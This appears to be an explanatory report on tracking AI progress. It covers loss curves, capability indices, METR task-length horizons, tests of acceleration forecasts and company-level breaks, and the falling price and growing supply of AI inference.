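In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired each year's public model design with each year's public training text, from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models with every pairing. Better text reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or almost a doubling each year. Public methods were therefore improving while OpenAI's loss stood still, although results from small models may not carry over to the largest ones.

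For now, the backlog explanation fits the public facts better. If it is correct, OpenAI's loss should fall more slowly once the company has used up the stored improvements, probably during 2027, whereas a lasting speedup in research should keep the loss falling steeply. A chart of loss against training compute, which Raschka asks for, would help distinguish the two explanations by showing how much of the drop came from larger runs.

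### What loss leaves out

Anthropic published its loss curve on 4 December 2026. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not depend on the RL stage, and Techkoll reports Kaplan's view that large-scale RL greatly improved models while hardly changing their loss.

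The best example is a pair of OpenAI models. Lorica points out that GPT-4o had about the same loss as o3, the first full-scale successor to OpenAI's early reasoning models. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from dozens of tests, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149. For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024 scored 130 and GPT-5 from 2025 scored 150.

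This matters for the proposal to base safety limits on loss. Two of Anthropic's objections, as Lorica summarises them, are that companies held to a loss limit would have a reason to get more out of RL, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, but METR considers the change less clear than OpenAI's, according to Techkoll. One reason is that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, so there was no flat period to contrast with the faster decline. The two companies used different test texts, so their loss levels are not directly comparable.

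METR also found no matching break in capability scores in early 2026, either in ECI or in its own index. In a research note of 5 December, which received less review than METR's reports, METR's Megan Kinniment and two colleagues offered a possible explanation. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, while most capability tests let a model write thousands of tokens before answering, and models differ in how well they use that extra writing. A company can therefore raise its scores while its loss stays flat, as OpenAI did from 2024, and its loss can later drop without an equally sharp rise in scores.

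### Four measures and eight curves

The evidence for the 2024 acceleration is stronger than for the one in 2026 because more data have come in since. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for it on four measures. Three of them, including ECI, use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, so it can compare models that took different tests. Ho and colleagues had earlier proposed using such a scale to detect accelerations.

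The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, covering progress from 2023 onwards. The curves were a straight line, separate lines for reasoning and other models, a line with at most one bend, and five curves that steepen continuously. The steepest of these reaches infinity at a finite date. They then judged each curve by its forecasts:

1. Fit the curve to the data up to a cutoff date.
2. Forecast the results from the following six months and measure the errors.
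3. Move the cutoff forward by one result and repeat.
4. Compare the average errors, then drop some of the data to see whether the ranking changes.

| Measure | Contents | First cutoff | Acceleration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Dozens of tests | June 2024 | Yes |
| METR's task length, on a log scale | Software tasks | January 2024 | Yes |
| Combined maths index | Several maths tests | September 2024 | Yes |
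| WeirdML index | Unusual machine-learning problems | January 2025 | No |

Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts on the three measures that accelerated. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI puts ECI growth at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, against 6 for other models. At 6 points a year, the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 would have taken more than three and a half years, but OpenAI released the two models eleven months apart.

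Several of the steepening curves forecast almost equally well, so the study can't establish a precise growth rate or whether progress is still accelerating. It also can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of other changes around the same time, including heavier use of RL and more computing per answer.

WeirdML may differ from the three measures that accelerated because it gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent RL training has not focused on. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where RL works best because a computer can check answers automatically. Epoch AI cautions that progress on harder-to-check tasks may not have sped up as much.

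The date of the break is less certain than the break itself. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration in ECI to April 2024 and a smaller acceleration in METR's measure to October 2024. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. If the April date were exact, reasoning models could not have started the acceleration, but such dates are usually uncertain by months.

### Measuring AI by the length of tasks

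METR asks how long a task can be before an AI fails it half the time. It times skilled people on software tasks, then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which p is 50%. If h is four hours and β is 0.7, the model completes a one-hour task about 73% of the time and a sixteen-hour task about 27% of the time.

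METR's original 2025 study found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that after METR enlarged its set of tasks, the estimated doubling time was 196 days (range 162 to 223) for 2019 to 2025 and 131 days (range 107 to 161) since 2023. The two ranges do not overlap.

METR (2026) explains that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that people can hand over every task shorter than four hours. It also explains that doubling the horizon does not double the share of work that AI can do.

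The human task times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with more realistic assumptions about them. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One untested possibility is that METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could affect the trend.

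Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the assumption that each tenfold increase in task length is equally hard for an AI. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, he found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so a jump from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Because models passed through most of the 2-to-30-minute range before or around the arrival of reasoning models, METR's chart, if anything, understates how much progress sped up afterwards.

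METR's task-length measure has begun to run out of hard tasks. In March 2026, METR (2026) wrote that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Fixing one modelling mistake lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR put Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, at "at least" 16 hours, the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. In the title of its November update, METR described capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues 2026). If measured task lengths stop rising after April 2026, that would therefore be weak evidence that capabilities have plateaued.

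### A plateau forecast from February 2026

While task length was still rising quickly, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) wrote in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that "it is plausible that AI capabilities may plateau soon". They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, the latest being GPT-5.1 Codex Max from November 2025. The best fit put the curve's midpoint at 6 June 2025, eight months before their preprint. They wrote that the data "does not support exponential growth, even in shorter-term horizons".

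An S-curve of this type reaches half its ceiling at the midpoint. The best models of mid-2025 had horizons of about one and a half to two hours, so the curve implies a ceiling of roughly three to four hours. A higher figure was public by 3 January 2026, more than a month before the preprint. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast episode with METR's David Rein, gives 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025. On 20 February METR put Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours, according to akimakimov (2026), in *AGI Progress Journal*. Even a horizon 20% shorter would be about three times the implied ceiling.

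The forecast failed because it placed the S-curve's midpoint close to the date of the forecast, a common error in early S-curve fits. Ge and colleagues also fitted the horizon in minutes, while METR fits its logarithm. In minutes, a 10% miss is half a minute for a five-minute horizon but fifteen minutes for a horizon of two and a half hours, so the shape of the curve depended largely on a few recent models. Their S-curve had a much smaller error than METR's exponential, but that error was measured on the data used to fit the curve. Epoch AI's test is harder to pass because it scores forecasts on later data.

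The paper also hedges its claims. Its stated aim was to highlight "the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", and it calls continued exponential improvement plausible. It correctly notes that "it is impossible to rule out either alternative from data alone". The version for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position*, has a firmer subtitle, "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially". Its abstract repeats that the midpoint has passed and also calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

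Their second model treats ability as the product of a base model's quality and the quality of its reasoning, each of which follows its own S-curve. A new component can keep the total growing exponentially while an older one levels off, so progress continues only as long as breakthroughs keep coming. They put the midpoint of the base-model curve at November 2024 and the midpoint of the reasoning curve at June 2026.

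OpenAI's loss data support half of this. Its base models stalled from 2023 to 2025, and progress came from reasoning. But base models then improved sharply in 2026, and an S-curve past its midpoint doesn't do that without another breakthrough. METR was also still reporting rapid improvement in reasoning in November 2026, five months after the second midpoint.

The exponential also missed, in the other direction. If the horizon had doubled every 131 days from Opus 4.5, it would have been about 10 hours when Mythos Preview came out. Ajeya Cotra made a set of forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. A month later, she wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that her software engineering forecasts already seemed much too conservative.

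### One industry curve, several companies

Most charts of AI progress show the best score any company has reached by each date. Such charts can hide a company's acceleration until that company takes the lead. In the invented example below, company A's yearly gain doubles from 6 points to 12 after year 1, and company B's doubles from 8 to 16 after year 3.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
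| Company A | 120 | 126 | 138 | 150 | 162 | 174 | 186 |
| Company B | 118 | 126 | 134 | 142 | 158 | 174 | 190 |
| Best score | 120 | 126 | 138 | 150 | 162 | 174 | 190 |
| Gain in best score | | 6 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 16 |

B's break does not show up in the best score until year 6, two years after it happened. The industry then appears to speed up a second time, although each company sped up only once.

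The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in late 2026, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that the 2024 acceleration in the best ECI score was an acceleration at OpenAI, which held the lead for a while afterwards. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models showed no increase in 2024 but roughly doubled in late 2025. Because that rate had been slightly higher than OpenAI's to begin with, Anthropic then caught up and took the lead.

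On 5 November, METR reported that abilities at Anthropic had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the report as attributing most of the increase to AI doing AI research. The cause of Anthropic's break matters because, if METR is right, better models speed up the work on the next ones, and progress could keep accelerating.

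nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reasoning RL later than OpenAI. Nobody credited AI coding assistants with OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, when they were much weaker, so a similar doubling a year later may not need them as an explanation. METR had access to internal evidence that could bear on this. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

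The estimated size of Anthropic's break depends on which model marks it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports two estimates that Anthropic made soon after Mythos Preview. With a break at Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times. With a break at Opus 4.6, only about two months before Mythos Preview, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.28 times, but this estimate depends almost entirely on one model.

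That model could also have been a single jump, after which the old rate resumes. dprkay (2026) replotted METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits the data well. This would mean a lasting acceleration, but a smaller one than METR's doubling.

Revenue, like test scores, is an ambiguous sign of acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd looked for confirmation outside the benchmarks after Mythos. He found that the leading companies' revenue growth seemed to be accelerating because of Anthropic, whose growth might slow to the industry's rate now that it had caught up with OpenAI. He thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to greatly accelerate progress.

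### Whether anything gave warning

The seven kinds of signal were mostly misleading here. Pretraining was a lagging component in 2024, when OpenAI's loss had stopped falling but capability scores kept rising. The second signal was a missed schedule, as many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023 and OpenAI released it in August 2025. Both were false alarms of a slowdown in capability scores, which were already rising faster than before.

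The useful evidence was a new method with room to improve. Researchers had known since 2022 that models solve more problems when they write out their reasoning, but OpenAI's September 2024 release was the first clear public sign that training a model to reason worked at scale. The release came five months after Epoch AI's date for the break in ECI and one month before its date for the break in METR's measure, so it gave little or no warning. Recognising the ECI break from scores took longer still, since the analysis that dated it to April 2024 used models released as late as November 2025.

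There was some public warning of the 2026 drop in loss. In 2025 Epoch AI forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because the reasons for limiting GPT-5's compute were temporary. A reader who also knew that larger runs reliably lower the loss could have expected OpenAI's curve to turn down within a year or two. The curve was private until nine months after the bend, so OpenAI's staff could see the break long before anyone else.

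## The price and supply of AI inference

Developers pay once to train a model, but pay for inference every time somebody uses it. Reaching a given test score gets several times cheaper each year. Total spending has still risen steeply, and some new models cost more per token than the ones they replaced.

### Four quantities

People who say that AI is getting cheaper may mean any of these:

| Quantity | What it measures | Recent direction |
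|---|---|---|
| Price per token | What a provider charges to read or write a million tokens | Falling for cheap models, rising for some flagships |
| Price of a fixed score | The cheapest way to reach a certain test result | Falling about 5- to 30-fold a year |
| Cost per task | Tokens used on a task, times their price | Rising for the best models |
| Total spending | Everything customers pay | Rising |

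Suppose a chatbot explains a software bug in 2,000 tokens. At $10 per million tokens, the explanation costs 2 cents. A year later the price is $2 per million, so the same explanation costs 0.4 cents. But the customer now uses an agent, a model that works through many steps by itself, to repair the bug. The agent takes 40 turns, and in each turn it writes 1,000 tokens and re-reads everything it wrote in earlier turns. Altogether it writes 40,000 tokens and re-reads 1,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 39), or 780,000. If reading and writing cost the same, the repair costs $1.64.

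Although tokens have become five times cheaper, the task the customer pays for has become about 80 times more expensive. A customer who used to ask about three bugs a month and now hands over ten spends $16.40 a month instead of 6 cents. Forty turns per task is realistic, since Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of an industry talk, gives a range of 20 to 100 for agents.

Token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026). Prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class. Neither rate is fast enough to explain a 600-fold fall in six years, which requires prices to halve every eight months. Much of the total probably came from new classes of model that were cheaper from the start.

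Spending rose as prices fell. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $65 billion and OpenAI's at $40 billion in October 2026. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling roughly every month, valued at the prices outside customers pay (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). That pace would multiply their use about 4,000-fold in a year, so it can't last long. Economists use the term Jevons paradox for this pattern, in which a resource gets cheaper and people find so many more uses for it that they spend more on it in total.

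### How fast a fixed score gets cheaper

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, assembled the largest dataset they knew of on the cost of running models on tests. They collected token prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from Internet Archive copies of pages by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, and used the lowest price offered for each model. They multiplied this price by the number of tokens the model used on a test, as recorded by Epoch AI, to get the cost of the test.

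They kept only models that beat earlier ones on score or price, since a careful buyer would ignore the rest. Then they fitted this equation to each test:

ln(cost) = b₀ + b₁ × ln(s / (1 − s)) + b₂ × t

Here, s is the share of questions a model gets right and t is the time in years. The middle term stretches the scale near 100%, so going from 90% to 95% counts as a bigger gain than going from 50% to 55%. If b₂ is −1.67, the cost of reaching the same score falls by a factor of e^1.67, or about 5.3, each year.

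| Test | Price points | Yearly fall in cost | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) | 53 | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Mock AIME (competition maths) | 42 | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 13 | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

A factor below 1 means costs rose, so the software data don't rule out an increase. With every model included, the yearly falls shrank to 3.8-fold, 7.0-fold and 1.6-fold.

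To isolate the effect of better methods, they removed the effects of cheaper chips and competition. Anyone can download an open-weight model and sell access to it, so its price should stay close to what it costs to run. They measured the fall in price for open-weight models alone and divided it by the yearly fall in chip costs. The competition factor below is the fall in price for all models divided by the fall for open-weight models.

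| Factor in the yearly fall | Science | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Better algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Product | 5.3 | 11.7 |

"Algorithms" here covers everything except hardware and margins, including better training data. Both tests give an estimate of about threefold a year, but the 90% ranges are wide, from 1.5 to 6.8 for science and from 1.4 to 7.9 for maths. The estimate also applies only to models that improved on earlier ones. Across all open-weight models, the cost of a given science score fell 1.2-fold a year, less than cheaper chips alone should have reduced it. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers were improving other things, such as speed.

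The chip adjustment contains a small error. Its source found that chip performance per dollar improves about 30% a year, which lowers costs by 23%, but the adjustment treats this as a 30% fall in cost. Correcting the error raises the algorithmic factor to about 3.5. Using Epoch AI's newer estimate that performance per dollar improves 49% a year brings the factor back to 3.1.

Epoch AI found a faster decline over a longer period. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) measured the cost of reaching given scores on five tests of maths, science and games. From 2023, that cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) puts the annual decline at 16- to 19-fold for maths and 7- to 10-fold for games. In January 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 series reached 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30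 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question.

Epoch AI's earlier estimates, from 2025, were more scattered, with prices falling 9- to 900-fold a year depending on the test and the score. That analysis used the price per token, so a model that needed ten times as many tokens to reach the same score looked no more expensive. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* uses cost per task and estimates that a given level of ability cost about a thirtieth as much in August 2026 as a year before. These differences compound in a forecast. Over three years, a 5-fold yearly fall makes a score 125 times cheaper, a 13-fold fall about 2,200 times and a 30-fold fall 27,000 times.

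The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest soon after a model first reaches it. According to Roodman and Bye, the cost initially falls 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year, but two years later this slows to 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that the first company to reach a score can briefly charge extra for it. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar spread, with costs falling 31-fold a year in the highest band of science scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

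The 13-fold average therefore mixes new score levels with old ones. If models stopped reaching new scores, the existing levels would age and the average would fall towards 4.7-fold, even if chips and software kept improving as before. Comparing score levels of the same age avoids mistaking this fall for a break in the trend.

Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, objected that AI companies lose money and that falling prices partly reflect investor subsidies. The objection has some force for companies that train the models, but it is weaker for open-weight models, whose hosts have less reason to sell at a loss. In Gundlach and colleagues' main estimates, the cost of reaching a given score with open-weight models still fell about 4.6-fold a year.

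### Where the savings come from

To write a token, a chip reads the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) from memory and does arithmetic with them. Reading is often the slower step. Suppose a chip rents for $10 an hour, reads 4 terabytes a second and does 2,000 trillion operations a second, and the model has 100 billion parameters of 8 bits each, or 100 gigabytes. When it serves a single conversation, the chip can read the whole model 40 times a second, so it writes 40 tokens a second.

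Batching serves many conversations at once, so a single pass through the parameters produces a token for each conversation. A token also takes about 200 billion operations, which limits the chip to 10,000 tokens a second.

| Conversations at once | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | $69 |
| 10 | 400 | $6.90 |
| 100 | 4,000 | $0.69 |
| 250 | 10,000 | $0.28 |
| 500 | 10,000 | $0.28 |

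In this example, batching makes tokens 250 times cheaper, and beyond that point larger batches don't reduce the cost further. Real chips reach this limit sooner because each conversation also takes up its own memory.

Caching stores the results of processing text so that a model doesn't have to process the same text again. Gundlach and colleagues put the price of cached tokens at around a tenth of the normal price. At that discount, the agent's repair in the earlier example would cost about 24 cents instead of $1.64. Once all the repeated text is cached, caching can't provide further savings.

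Lowering the numerical precision of each parameter from 16 bits to 4 cuts the data to be read to a quarter, so the gain is at most about fourfold. Models lose accuracy if developers go much below 4 bits.

Cuts to profit margins have the clearest limit. If 60% of a provider's price is margin, the price can fall 2.5-fold before it just covers costs. The competition factor for maths was 2.5 a year, so one year at that rate would use up a 60% margin and two years an 84% margin.

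Companies also train small models on the output of larger ones, a method called distillation. This will keep yielding savings as long as the best large models improve. For any fixed score, though, there is presumably a smallest model that can reach it. Gundlach and colleagues found a hint of such a floor in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. These were the cheapest open-weight models at high scores, but ordinary models were cheaper at the lowest scores. The researchers suggest that each "expert", or part of the model, needs a minimum size to be useful.

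| Source of savings | One-off gain? | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips | No | Slower progress in chipmaking |
| Lower precision | Yes | Models become inaccurate |
| Smaller models trained on larger ones | Partly | The smallest model that can reach the score |
| Batching | Yes | The chip's arithmetic or memory is full |
| Caching | Yes | All repeated text comes from storage |
| Thinner margins | Yes | The price only covers costs |

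Going from 16 bits to 4 and from a 60% margin to none would together cut prices tenfold, which is about eleven months of decline at 13-fold a year. A processor designer in 2000 could count the gate delays left in a clock cycle, but an outsider can't work out how much room for improvement is left in inference, because Gundlach and colleagues do not divide the algorithmic factor among batching, precision and smaller models. If every gain except cheaper chips ended, costs would halve about every 21 months instead of every three.

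### Capacity for running agents

The supply of inference has grown faster than the number of operations that chips can do. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while their capacity for 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. The remaining 1.8-fold gain came from chips better suited to running agents. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) describes the index behind the 4.6-fold figure, which accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic.

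Agents depend heavily on memory because they keep returning to the same long text. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, explains that the stored results of long conversations strain a chip's fastest memory, so operators have to move some of those results to slower memory. They also try to send each conversation back to the machine that already holds its results. A chip with more memory can therefore serve more agents without doing more arithmetic. This gain may also be partly one-off, since designers will eventually match memory to arithmetic for this kind of work.

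The number of AI agents the world can run depends mostly on which model they use. Stewart reports an estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents at once on the most capable models, or almost 2 billion on a cheap one. The estimate is based on projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the scarcest part. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) notes that data centre construction could delay the chips' use.

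It is unclear whether anyone will want so many agents, but for now supply is short. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Both estimates could be right, because the agent estimate includes chips that nobody has made yet.

### Signals of a break in the price

Price increases by providers are the most visible signal. The investor Tunguz (2026), in *The Unsustainable Subsidy*, tracked three years of list prices and found that flagship models became cheaper and then more expensive again. He estimates that Google's flagship prices rose threefold a year. But a new flagship is usually a better product, so its price is weak evidence of what it costs to reach a fixed score. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case of a company changing the price of an existing proprietary model. A price increase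 on an unchanged model would therefore be unusual, and a much stronger sign of rising costs.

Chip rental prices directly affect the cost of a token, but they vary depending on how they are measured. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put Nvidia's B200 chip at $9.52 an hour on 28 November and the newer B300 at $10.85. In mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), the median advertised price of the older H100 was $3.53, 29% above the price in actual transactions. That gap is much larger than a 5% move in a week.

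Even a large rise in GPU rents would slow the fall in the price of inference without reversing it, because rents would have to triple every year to cancel a threefold yearly gain from algorithms. One-year contracts are a better guide than short rentals to whether buyers expect a shortage to last, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s B200 Rental Data Covers Spot and Fixed-Term Contracts* (2026) describes data that separate the two kinds of rental.

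Chips alone improve by 1.3- to 1.5-fold a year, so the rest of a 13-fold annual fall in cost, roughly ninefold, has to come from software and margins. That part of the decline could disappear. If the cost of recently reached scores began to fall at close to the rate for chips, it would mean that the gains from software and margins had run out.

The cost per task of running the best models is rising fast. On the three tests that Gundlach and colleagues studied, running the record-holding model became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task on one reasoning test with a high-effort version of o3. According to Conffab, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 through a full set of tests costs more than $4,000. Among models that improved on earlier ones, about half of the progress on science questions was associated with higher spending per test, but the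 share was much smaller for maths and software.

Epoch AI argues that this burden may not last, because the cost of any given ability falls quickly after a model first reaches it. If the cost fell 13-fold a year, a $3,000 task would cost about $230 after one year and $18 after two. But buyers may not pay the initial price, as airlines wouldn't pay for Concorde. Developers would then have less reason to build models that are expensive to run, and fewer new abilities would appear and then become cheaper.

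The warning levels in this table are judgements.

| Signal | Latest reading | Published by | Reading that would count as a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider prices | Flagship prices rising, July 2026 | Tunguz | Several providers raise prices on unchanged models |
| Chip rental | B200 at $9.52 an hour, 28 November 2026 | EconoTimes | Rents double within a year, on one-year contracts too |
| Software and hardware gains | 3-fold and 1.4-fold a year, to November 2025 | Gundlach and colleagues | Scores first reached in the past year get less than 10 times cheaper a year |
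| Best models' cost per task | Up 3- to 18-fold a year, to November 2025 | Gundlach and colleagues | A task costs more than a skilled person's pay for it, and customers move to cheaper models |

Roodman and Bye found that the price of reaching a new score initially falls 75-fold per year. The 10-fold level is well below that, so ordinary variation between tests should seldom bring the rate down that far. The data behind the last two rows are a year old, so Epoch AI's 13-fold estimate from September 2026 is better evidence that the software gains have continued.
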